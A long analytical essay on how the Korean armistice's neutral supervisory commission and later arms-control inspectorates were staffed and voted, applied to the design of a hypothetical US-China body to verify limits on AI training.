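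Time reported that a force of F-100 jets was among the first new arrivals. In *Memorandum From the Secretary of the Army (Brucker)* (1957), Army Secretary Brucker told the secretary of defence on 27 June that modernisation without the Honest John rocket and the 280 mm gun would be "an illusion". According to Nuclear Brief's *A history of U.S. Nuclear Weapons in South Korea* (2005), the first nuclear weapons arrived in January 1958, in five systems that included the Honest John. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea for 33 years, with up to eight types there at one point in the late 1960s.

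New American jets were a reasonable answer to several hundred northern ones, but nuclear rockets went further than anything the Americans had accused the northern side of bringing in. A French diplomat had foreseen this problem in May and asked for an assurance that the United States would not go beyond the northern side in the kind of weapons it introduced. Runyon had similarly warned in 1956 against measures that went well beyond what past northern violations could justify.

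The objection under paragraphs 61 and 62 is therefore stronger for 1957 than for 1956. As in 1956, the UNC described its action as temporary and reserved to itself the decision on when to end it. But if the purpose was to restore the balance that the armistice had frozen, it is hard to explain why the UNC needed a new class of weapon.

### Why the commission made no finding

The usual two–two split was enough to prevent a finding against the UNC. But even four impartial members would have had trouble deciding the case, because it raised two questions.

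The commission could easily confirm that the UNC had stopped observing paragraph 13(d), because Litzenberg had said so. Whether the UNC was entitled to stop depended on what the northern side had imported since July 1953, and the commission had no inspectors who could find out. Its earlier visit to Uiju had settled nothing, and the Americans doubted that their own evidence would persuade even the Swiss and Swedes. The commission also had no clear authority to decide whether one side's breach released the other from its obligations.

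The commission had difficulty even with its routine reports. Sweden and Switzerland wanted to evaluate only troop figures, because the UNC no longer supplied any on weapons. Poland and Czechoslovakia objected, perhaps because leaving weapons out would make the UNC's decision to stop reporting them look normal. In the autumn the commission sent the MAC two separate reports for June, one on troops and one on weapons. From July onwards its reports covered only troops, and the Poles and Czechoslovaks eventually signed those for August to October.

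Jonsson finds that after these events, both North and South wanted the commission to remain. It could no longer embarrass either of them by inspecting ports, and it gave them a place to talk.

### North Korea removes the delegations it had nominated

Communist rule ended in Poland and Czechoslovakia in 1989, and over the next few years the Soviet Union collapsed and China moved closer to South Korea. North Korea became more isolated. Zala and colleagues write that it was already obstructing the delegations on its side before it expelled them.

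North Korea's open quarrel with the armistice bodies began on 25 March 1991, when the UNC for the first time appointed a South Korean general as its senior member on the MAC. North Korea refused to recognise him, arguing that it had made the armistice with the UN forces and not with South Korea, and stopped cooperating in the MAC. The four NNSC governments met in Bern that August and agreed to continue their work as best they could.

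Czechoslovakia was due to split in two at the end of 1992. That September the four governments met again in Prague and discussed keeping its seat by having the Czech Republic and Slovakia take turns or send a mixed delegation. North Korea accepted neither and expelled the delegation the following April, after almost forty years. Zala and colleagues give the date as 10 April 1993, though sources differ on the day. The MAC had agreed that the NNSC could continue with three members.

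The break-up of Czechoslovakia gave North Korea a convenient legal argument, because the armistice named a state that no longer existed. But North Korea also expelled the delegation from Poland, which had not broken up, on 28 February 1995. The head of the Swiss delegation had predicted this before the Czechoslovaks left.

Poland and Czechoslovakia were both friendly communist states when the northern side nominated them in February 1952. By the early 1990s, they had democratic governments that wanted good relations with the West. The commission still formally had two members from each side, but to Pyongyang all four must have seemed to lean towards the South, and two of the delegations were living on North Korean territory.

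Another possible explanation is that North Korea wanted to get rid of the bodies that supervised the armistice, whoever belonged to them. It had been boycotting the MAC for two years before it expelled anyone from the NNSC, and China withdrew from the MAC in 1994. The dispute over the South Korean general had nothing to do with Poland or Czechoslovakia. The two explanations are compatible. North Korea had a reason to keep the commission while it had friends there, even when it did not trust them, and it had much less to lose by abandoning the whole system after they changed sides.

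North Korea did not nominate other states to replace the expelled members. The armistice listed the four members by name, so replacing one would have meant amending it, which required the UNC's consent. Iran had replaced Canada on the 1973 commission in Vietnam, but Iran, like Canada, was an American ally, and both sides still had some use for the arrangement.

In 1956 the UNC sent the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors out of the South because they were too loyal to the northern side. North Korea sent both countries' delegations home in the 1990s because their governments no longer sided with it. The armistice had tied each seat to a government's alignment in 1952 and had no procedure for what to do if that alignment changed.

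### The commission today

Poland remained a member after it left North Korea. According to the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC*, Poland now sends two officers for short periods about twice a year. Sweden and Switzerland each keep five officers in Korea permanently.

After February 1995 the northern side's seats were normally empty, so the commission lacked the equal numbers it needed to act. The Swedes and Swiss kept meeting regularly in the conference building to show that the commission still existed. When a Polish officer visits, the numbers can be equal on paper if only the Swedish or the Swiss member attends. This still doesn't provide the balance the rule was meant to protect, because the Polish officer comes from the southern side and North Korea does not deal with him.

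The commission has more to do than it did in the decades after 1956. Its officers inspect military units and deployment areas in and outside the Demilitarised Zone, observe large exercises and investigate incidents. They also teach South Korean units about the armistice. They have continuous contact with the UNC, the American forces in Korea and the South Korean armed forces, but none with the North.

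This work can help show whether the southern side is keeping to the armistice, and an outside report is useful when North Korea accuses that side of provoking an incident. But no member of the commission can check the North Korean side. Poland, which China and North Korea nominated to the commission, joined NATO in 1999 and Sweden followed in 2024, so two of the three remaining members are now American allies.

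## How later arms control staffed inspection between rivals

On 31 October 1958, more than two years after inspectors had left Korea's ports, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a nuclear test ban. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the only certain way to tell them apart was to send people to the site. For much of the conference, which lasted 353 meetings, the three governments argued over who those people should be and who could send them (Jacobson and Stein, 1966, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*).

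### The test-ban control commission

By Christmas the three had agreed on a control commission of seven states. They would hold permanent seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other four states for two-year terms. The West wanted the four to be one state from each side and two neutrals. The Soviet Union replied that the West already held two of the three permanent seats, so it asked for one Western state, one neutral and two of its own friends. In 1961 the West offered the Soviet side equal numbers on a larger commission.

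The table assumes that each side votes together and a simple majority decides.

| Proposal | Western seats | Soviet-side seats | Neutral seats | Neutral votes needed to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western, 1959 | 3 | 2 | 2 | West one, Soviet side both |
| Soviet, 1959 | 3 | 3 | 1 | The only one, for either side |
| Western, 1961 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Two, for either side |

The Soviet plan of 1959 would have put its one neutral member in the position India held in Vietnam. The Western plan of 1961 would have divided that responsibility among three neutral states, so that no single government had to answer for every verdict.

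These numbers mattered only if the majority could decide. On 30 January 1959 the Soviet Union listed the decisions it thought should require the consent of all three nuclear powers, including on-site inspections and findings of a violation. The West would accept a veto over amendments, changes to the detection methods and the choice of the chief administrator, but it would not let a country veto an inspection of itself. American scientists had just reported that underground tests were harder to identify than experts had thought, so many more inspections would be needed. Jacobson and Stein think this gave Moscow a further reason to want a veto.

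The two sides were just as far apart on who would work at the 160 to 170 monitoring posts:

| | Western plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at each post | 32, none from the host country | Up to 30, all from the host country |
| Foreigners from the other side | Part of the international staff | One or two "controllers", later four or five |
| Who decides on a visit to a suspicious site | Fixed technical criteria | The commission, with a veto for each nuclear power |

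With communications and support workers, the Western plan needed 61 people at each post, or about 10,000 altogether. The whole United Nations Secretariat had little more than 4,000. The Soviet plan was cheaper and less intrusive. The host country's staff would run the equipment while a handful of foreign controllers watched. The controllers could seal the instruments, countersign reports and record a dissent, much as a Swedish officer could in Korea.

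The West later moved some way towards the Soviet view of staffing. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, describes an Anglo-American draft of April 1961 that reserved a third of the technical staff posts for Soviet citizens and a third for Britons and Americans, but barred all staff from taking instructions from their governments. Finkelstein, an officer of the Carnegie Endowment, thought this would confuse the staff about whom they served. He would have preferred an impartial administrator over inspectors who openly represented their countries.

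### Three administrators instead of one

On 21 March 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its agreement to a single administrator and proposed a council of three instead, with one member each from the Soviet side, the West and the uncommitted countries. The council could act only if all three agreed. People called this a "troika", the word Library and Archives Canada uses for the commissions in Indochina. Seats on those commissions were divided in a similar way, but the proposed council's voting rule was much stricter, because in Vietnam two members could outvote the third on most questions.

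This veto would also have been more damaging, because the administrator was supposed to run the inspections from day to day. Each member of the council could have stopped a team from leaving, as well as blocking what the commission said afterwards.

Washington's reasons for refusing appear in a memorandum by John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, in the US State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. McCloy thought the council would nullify independent inspection and that accepting it here would also make controls on general disarmament unreliable. He also linked the council to the Soviet campaign to replace the single UN secretary-general.

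The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, was less sure what Moscow wanted. In *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, he offered five guesses. The Soviet Union might have been trying to make the Americans break off the talks, to gain time or concessions, to fold the talks into wider disarmament negotiations, or to avoid setting a precedent. Or it might have found it awkward to accept a single administrator while attacking the secretary-general. Dean noted that the Soviet delegation made its demand before hearing any of the new Western proposals, which included parity on the commission. Equal seats therefore did not settle the matter, at least at that point.

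Finkelstein's objection applies to many kinds of veto. A country can always obstruct inspectors on its own soil, but if it has no right to do so, the obstruction is evidence against it. A legal veto gives it an excuse, and the countries it cheats may struggle to convince anyone else that it is cheating. He added that a government could also obstruct inspection quietly, by vetoing the budget or rejecting every candidate for administrator.

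In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed dropping the control organisation and relying on each country's own instruments. By early 1963 Moscow would allow three inspections a year, while the Americans had lowered their demand from between ten and twelve to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the control commission never met. The treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal and banned the rest, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

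### What the planners took from Korea and Indochina

In June 1956 the New Zealand editorial in Papers Past said the Korean experience should hold useful lessons for disarmament inspection, and a warning for the West. Western delegates had already cited it as a warning at Geneva in 1954, when they argued against giving seats to Poland and Czechoslovakia.

The test-ban negotiators seem to have had the UN in mind rather than Korea. Jacobson and Stein trace the Western position to deadlock in the Security Council, and the Soviet position to years of being outvoted in the General Assembly. Those experiences could have produced the same fears even without the example of Korea.

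The best link between the NNSC and later arms control inspection is the analyst Fred Iklé. He dismissed the NNSC as neither neutral nor supervisory, and he led a 1962 study of how to organise disarmament inspection for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Jacobson and Stein cite the study for its distinction between "impartial" inspection, by people with no tie to the rivals, and "adversary" inspection, by the rivals themselves. A commission filled with each side's friends mixes the two awkwardly. That fits Iklé's low opinion of the NNSC, though it does not prove that he drew the distinction from Korea.

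Other specialists passed over the commissions. In *Arms Control Agreements*, Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues (1968) compared inspection systems at length for the American disarmament agency. Several of them knew peace missions well, and one had helped to run the UN's truce observers in Palestine. But their index has no entry for Korea or Indochina, and they mention divided Korea and Vietnam as obstacles to an arms agreement in the Far East. Perhaps they thought of the commissions as peacekeeping, a separate subject. *The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea*, a study published in Washington in 1970, is subtitled "a peacekeeping operation".

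Planners came to distrust the features that had caused trouble in the balanced commissions, above all a veto over sending inspectors, but there is little sign that they studied the commissions and rejected them.

### Direct mutual inspection

Finkelstein thought the rivals might do better to inspect each other. They would not have to negotiate over staff, budgets or votes, and each would get its information from people it trusted. He expected this to work best when there were two clear sides and the inspections did not intrude too far on the host's affairs.

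The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile forces under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and bases, and the other sent inspectors to check the declaration and watch the missiles being destroyed. By mid-1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

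Each could also make a fixed number of short-notice visits to declared sites:

| Years after the treaty took effect | Visits a year for each side | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4–8 | 15 | 75 |
| 9–13 | 10 | 50 |
| All thirteen | | 185 |

Before a visit, the inspecting side gave at least sixteen hours' notice but named the site only after its team had landed. The hosts then had to stop moving missiles at the site within about an hour and bring the inspectors to it within nine hours. Each side also kept up to thirty inspectors permanently at the gates of a plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

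Nobody had to allege a violation to use one of these visits. At Uiju in 1953, however, the UNC had to make an accusation first, and the northern side's nominees then quarrelled over its wording. Wainhouse and colleagues had suggested setting a minimum number of inspections as well as a maximum, so that asking for one would carry no stigma.

The treaty let American inspectors visit Soviet bases in Eastern Europe but gave them no right to search the armies of Soviet allies. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned for the Soviet Union, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. The Soviet government said it had transferred the missiles before signing the treaty.

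The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the United States could not use them to check its 2014 accusation that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. Like the MAC in Korea, the treaty's joint commission had no outside member and needed both sides' agreement, so it could not settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019, and other governments had to decide which of the two to believe.

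### A professional inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, employs its own inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors establish what happened at a site and report through a director general to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether the country has broken its obligations.

Professional inspectors still have nationalities. Wainhouse and colleagues noted that Soviet citizens seldom stayed at international organisations for more than two years, and that an employee who expects to return to a government job may find it hard to put the organisation first. The IAEA's board approves inspectors, but a country can refuse a particular one. Iran used this right in 2023 to bar several of the most experienced inspectors working there.

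Iran's case also shows that a divided board can still make a finding. In September 2005 the board voted 22 to 1 that Iran's years of undeclared nuclear work amounted to non-compliance. Venezuela voted no, and twelve members abstained, including Russia and China. The 22 were a majority of the whole board, so the resolution would have passed even if all the abstainers had voted no. On the NNSC, a Swiss abstention let the northern side decide the outcome, but here a third of the board could abstain without blocking or reversing a finding.

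The board's finding did not make Iran comply. In 2006 the board reported the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto action. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three with eleven abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed its nuclear sites soon afterwards. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency's inspectors left the country in early July. The board's majority in Vienna could not keep inspectors in Iran, just as the commission's majority in Saigon could not keep them in Hanoi.

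The agency's worst early failure was in Iraq, where inspectors regularly checked declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme. They discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Wainhouse and colleagues had warned in 1968 that the agency had not developed the means to find hidden plants. The agency has since gained wider powers in countries that accept them.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is also a weak test of inspection between great powers, because it works mainly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites to the agency, but excluded those with direct importance for national security.

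The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better test. Its inspectors watched both the United States and Russia destroy their declared chemical stockpiles. Its treaty also reverses the usual voting rule for surprise inspections. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The accused country would need 31 votes to block it, more than a few allies could supply. But no member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a great power would let the inspectors in.

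### Comparing the three designs

| | Balanced commission | Direct mutual inspection | Professional inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection? | The host, and often its friends on the commission | The host, which risks the other side leaving the treaty | The host, and sometimes a large majority of the council |
| Who writes the finding? | The member states' delegates, by vote | Each rival for itself | Staff report the facts, and the board votes on compliance |
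| Who sees the raw evidence? | Delegates from both sides | The inspecting side and the host | Mainly the staff, while governments get reports |
| What if a state changes sides? | It keeps its seat, and the balance is lost | There is no seat to lose, but its weapons may lie outside the treaty | One vote shifts on a large board |

The first row lists hosts in every column. In Korea, however, a host could let its allies on the commission obstruct inspection and say that it was waiting for them to agree. Under the other two designs, the host has to refuse in its own name.

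The last row depends heavily on the size of the body voting. India voted against Iran in 2005, while it was negotiating a nuclear agreement with Washington, and critics at home accused it of giving in to American pressure. The resolution would have passed without India's vote, by 21 to one. On the much smaller commission in Vietnam, a similar shift by India could have reversed the result. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the missile inspections continued in the new states that had inherited its sites. These inspections had no commission divided between East and West, so nobody had to decide whether Ukraine still belonged to the eastern side.

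Mutual inspection works best on raw evidence when the aim is to reassure the rivals. Finkelstein argued that inspection was mainly for this purpose, and that governments would decide for themselves how to respond to a violation. Mutual inspection works worst when the rivals need to convince anyone else. Carlson (2019), in *Verification of DPRK Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that experts and diplomats generally prefer multilateral verification, partly because of the IAEA's record and partly because countries without nuclear weapons want a process they can believe in.

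Wainhouse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which rivals would inspect each other, accompanied by a few international observers. The observers could confirm what the inspection team had seen but could not vote to stop the team. The national team leader could coordinate the observers' work but not give them orders, so that they would remain independent.

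## Whether balanced membership would suit an AI verification body

The United States and China began a new round of official talks on AI safety in 2026, but they have not agreed to inspect anything. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they had held a first dialogue by late September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced more talks and a channel for handling AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House text calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's term for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

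Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The American treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

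An inspection body is therefore still hypothetical, but researchers have drafted several.

### What there would be to check

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, mostly in large data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. They often describe the computing power of a collection of chips as the number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, that would do the same work.

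Two surveys cover most of the ways to check this activity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe ways to locate chips, rule out forbidden training runs and make sure safety tests use the real model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of evidence. Three come from devices: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that record things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

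| What the verifier checks | What instruments could show | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rough location, from how quickly a chip answers known servers | Counting chips, installing cameras, looking for undeclared ones |
| Data centres | Power use, heat and network traffic | Entering a suspected site and questioning staff |
| Training runs | Total computation, by rerunning part of the declared work | Deciding whether the code uses a forbidden method |
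| Use of a model | Whether it is the same model that went through testing | Deciding whether the tests were good enough |

Much of what the middle column lists does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they cover to need years of research, though inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues think people could evade the chip features and attached devices until engineers solve a long list of problems.

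Even perfect instruments would not settle the hardest question, which is whether an AI system is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nothing comparable can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. A verifier might establish exactly how much computation a training run used and still have to argue about whether the resulting model is dangerous.

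### Who would do the checking

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

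An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Under it, a technical body would keep registers of chips and coordinate inspections. The two powers would also run separate verification services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. This arrangement is a balanced commission with only one member on each side and no friendly or neutral states.

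*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would instead grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and other countries. The agency would try out data-centre inspections only in its fifth and last phase. China was not in that network, though it attended the wider AI summits that Belfield also wants to build on. Without China, the agency's members would find it easier to agree, but the countries it checked would be friends of the United States.

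Other proposals leave the membership open. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries and treats its design as a political question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a broad overview of verification methods, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses that relationship directly and draws on past cooperation. It has both Chinese and Western authors, so researchers in the two countries can at least work on the problem together.

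### Votes on sending a team

In Korea, commission members friendly to the accused side could delay an inspection, and in Vietnam in 1973 they could block one. The 2025 draft would let the accused country itself block an inspection. Every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to a challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site, so China and the United States could each veto a visit to one of its own sites. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

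Scher and colleagues say they modelled this procedure on the chemical weapons treaty, but they reversed the treaty's voting rule, which lets a visit go ahead unless a large majority objects. Their rule is much closer to the veto over inspections that the Soviet Union wanted in the 1959 test-ban talks.

The drafters may have assumed that neither power would sign without a veto. The draft gives each side other ways to protect itself, including its own intelligence gathering and, as a last resort, force against a forbidden project. But Finkelstein's objection to the test-ban veto also applies, because a legal right to refuse makes a refusal weaker evidence of guilt.

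The rule for training runs is better. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve a monitored run in writing before it starts. When the Korean commission split, the side that had brought in the aircraft kept them. Under this rule, the run cannot start if the inspectors split, so a country that wants to train a model has a reason to satisfy the other side's inspector.

The drawback is that either inspector can also block harmless work, and this might not affect the two countries equally. The country with more computing capacity would probably propose more large runs, so it would lose more of them to the other's refusals.

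Once installed, a camera or power meter keeps recording without a council vote, which would remove many of the quarrels that delayed teams in Korea. Someone still has to decide what to do when a reading looks wrong or the signal stops.

### How long inspectors would have

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The table shows how long the same work would take on more chips. It also gives times for a limit a hundred times higher, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Belfield describes as the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny in 2024. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, so the times for the larger ones are minimums.

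| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably not |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes |

The last column follows Scher and colleagues' judgement. *How to Catch a GPU* also uses the figure of 10,000, but the figure there is based on a single study and does not establish the smallest detectable site.

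The team bound for Uiju airfield left two days late. With 10,000 chips and the lower limit, a country could complete a forbidden training run in that time. It could also finish most of the run in the 24 hours the draft allows for granting access, even if the council agreed at once. With the higher limit, a two-day delay would hardly matter. A low limit may be safer in other ways, but it needs inspectors or instruments on site, because a team that has to travel will arrive too late.

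Some evidence would also last longer than the rest. An operator cannot move a data centre in an afternoon, but can copy a finished model onto a few drives and delete the records of how it was made.

Slow arguments about the rules are a separate danger. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If a council spent two years debating a new limit, a training run just under the old limit could by then produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computation when the debate began. A working agreement would slow this progress, but negotiators could not count on that while they were still arguing. The draft lets the head of the technical body tighten some rules immediately for thirty days, after which either power can veto the change.

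### Declared sites

The Korean inspectors watched ten ports and could not see what crossed the border elsewhere. The 2025 draft has a similar weakness. It would require each country to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility and hand over a register within 120 days. Inspectors could check the register against the hardware in those facilities, but a match would not prove that the register was complete.

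The most advanced chips are easier to trace than rifles because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of them. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left the factory and follow them to a data centre, which nobody could have done for the guns that reached North Korea. The method is weaker for chips already sold and for those China makes in its own factories, where inspectors would again need the host's permission.

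Inside a declared data centre, measurement can check the work the chips did as well as whether a load matches a list. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting". The operator declares what its chips did, a verifier reruns a sample of the work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. A forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of the total. If the operator can account for 97 per cent of those chip-hours, the missing 3 per cent is too little for a forbidden run that month. But it would be enough over two months, and several sites could share a run between them. The accounting therefore has to be very accurate and cover all the sites together.

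Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, would be the hardest to check. The draft allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring there. Governments are unlikely to accept anything else, but the automatic methods are not ready, and a government would probably hide a secret project at a military site.

### Members under instruction

Chinese officers told the nominally neutral Polish and Czechoslovak delegates in Korea what to say and when to stall. The on-site inspectors proposed by Scher and colleagues would at least not pretend to be neutral, because they would openly represent Washington and Beijing.

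Good measurements would limit what an inspector acting on government instructions could deny. If experts from both countries had checked a power meter that sent the same reading to both capitals, neither side could easily dispute the number. They could still dispute what it meant, as the inspectors at Uiju did after agreeing on part of what they saw. The draft leaves plenty of room for such disputes, because officials would have to decide which training methods to approve, which research to ban and whether a model's abilities were worrying enough to pause its training.

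A government can give orders to engineers too. A chip proves its location with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the main problems with relying on chips' own reports. Most AI chips are American designs, so China would have to trust American hardware to show that Americans were keeping the agreement. The United States would have the same problem with chips from China's Huawei. A hidden flaw in a chip would be much harder to notice than a delegate's refusal to leave camp.

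The head of the technical body would be in a position like India's in Vietnam. Both powers would have to agree on who was appointed to the four-year term, and presumably on any reappointment. A head who wanted a second term would have a reason to criticise the two sides about equally, whatever the evidence showed. A single longer term would remove that incentive.

### Inspectors who learn secrets

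General Ridgway worried that inspectors in Korea would study American weapons, and the UNC limited what they could examine. The risk is greater with AI because a trained model is a file, so an inspector who copied it would have the model itself, while one who photographed a gun would only have information about it.

The draft requires a country to report all the code and data for a monitored training run, under supervision and with safeguards against copying. The technical body must then pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both powers' verification services. This would make official the kind of sharing that Canada did secretly for Washington in Indochina. The requirement also conflicts with another clause in the same article, which limits what challenge inspectors pass on to information relevant to the agreement.

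Both governments have reason to be suspicious. American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft still hung over the safety talks in September 2026. In July, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Americans expect to learn that much from talks, Beijing will assume they hope to learn more from an inspection.

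Keeping companies' secrets out of published reports would protect the companies but make the findings less convincing. A verifier that could not show a company's code or data would be asking other countries to take its conclusion largely on trust, as the Vietnam commission did in 1962 when it withheld its legal study.

Technology could help most here. A verifier could rerun part of a company's work in a data centre that both countries trusted, and report only whether the result matched the declaration. But Scher and Thiergart call such trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Until it exists, they suggest physical access, which is available now but exposes far more information.

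### Finding a state for the middle

The Korean armistice tied seats to four named states, and the arrangement failed when two of them changed sides. The 2025 draft avoids this problem by naming only the United States and China. Adding a member aligned with neither would bring the problem back, because no one can know whether its government will still be independent in ten years.

AI also gives the two powers a new way to pressure that government. A country with an AI industry needs chips, and most of the best ones come from American companies and are subject to American export rules. Belfield proposes making access to chips a reward for good behaviour. A middle member that voted against its main supplier could put its AI industry at risk, so an agreement would have to guarantee that member's chip supply for as long as it served.

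| State | What it could offer | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An AI safety institute, and good working relations with both powers | China may dislike its defence ties with the United States |
| Switzerland | Strong technical universities, and long service on the NNSC | China may see it as Western, especially since it joined sanctions on Russia |
| India | A very large pool of software engineers | It has a border dispute with China and works with the United States on Asian security |
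| United Arab Emirates | Money and large data centres | It depends on American chips, and Washington has worried about its ties to Chinese companies |
| Brazil | Distance from both powers' security alliances | It has little experience with the most advanced AI |

Singapore looks the most suitable, but it is small and trades heavily with both powers, so it would be reluctant to decide their disputes alone. Three middle members, as the West proposed for the test-ban commission in 1961, would share the responsibility. Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil, for example, would be unlikely to all side with the same power on every question.

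Any of them would have difficulty finding skilled people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and the companies they count are all American or Chinese. A neutral inspectorate would probably have to recruit former employees of the companies it inspected. It would need fewer of them to count chips or check power meters, which electricians and auditors could learn to do, than to judge whether code contained a new training method.

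### Whether each side should bring its friends

Friendly or neutral states would be most useful if the two powers refused to admit each other's inspectors but would accept someone else's, which is roughly what happened in Korea. An inspector from a third country could look at a Chinese company's code and tell Washington only whether the company had broken a limit. Other countries would also have more reason to believe a finding if a state friendly to the accused had signed it. An AI disaster would affect many countries, and they may not want to leave the checking entirely to the two that are racing to develop the technology.

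But an American government that feared a secret Chinese project would hardly rely on the word of Singapore or Britain. Both the American and Chinese governments would want their own people to see the evidence. Delegations from friendly states would then be added to the American and Chinese inspectors instead of replacing them as intended, and each added delegation could cause delay or leak secrets.

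Even with equal numbers, the two sides' nominees would also differ in technical skill. The United States could nominate Britain, Japan or South Korea, all of which have AI safety institutes and strong technical industries. China has fewer close partners with comparable expertise, so it might have to train its nominees and tell them what to look for, which would closely resemble the twice-weekly meetings in Korea.

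These objections apply more strongly to inspection teams than to a governing board. A board sets rules, approves budgets and decides what counts as a violation. This requires less access to secret information than inspection does, and the board's decisions are more likely to last if members friendly to each side accept them.

### Limiting what a balanced board decides

A mixed design would keep a board with equal numbers from each side and three middle members, but the board would not decide when to send a team or whether to publish a report.

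| Step | Who decides | What the board could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a team | Each power, up to a yearly quota, or the staff when an instrument fails or a count is wrong | Change the quota for later years |
| Recording the facts | Professional staff, with American and Chinese inspectors and middle-state observers present | Comment afterwards |
| Reporting | Staff, by a fixed deadline, with technical secrets removed | Add separate statements |
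| Judging compliance | The board, by majority | Decide |
| Changing rules and budgets | The board, with broad agreement | Decide |

The quota could come from the 2025 draft, which caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. If each power could use its 20 inspections without asking the council, the cap would work like the one in the 1987 missile treaty. The idea for the observers comes from Wainhouse and colleagues' 1968 proposal.

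Suppose a declared Chinese data centre uses a fifth more power than its declared work should need. Under the draft, the technical body would pass the reading to Washington, and the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, which China could veto. Washington would know something was wrong, but other governments would have to rely mostly on its account. In the mixed design, the staff would have to ask for an explanation within hours and send a team if the explanation was not good enough. If the Chinese authorities turned the team away, the staff would report the refusal by the deadline, and board members friendly to China could not hold the report back.

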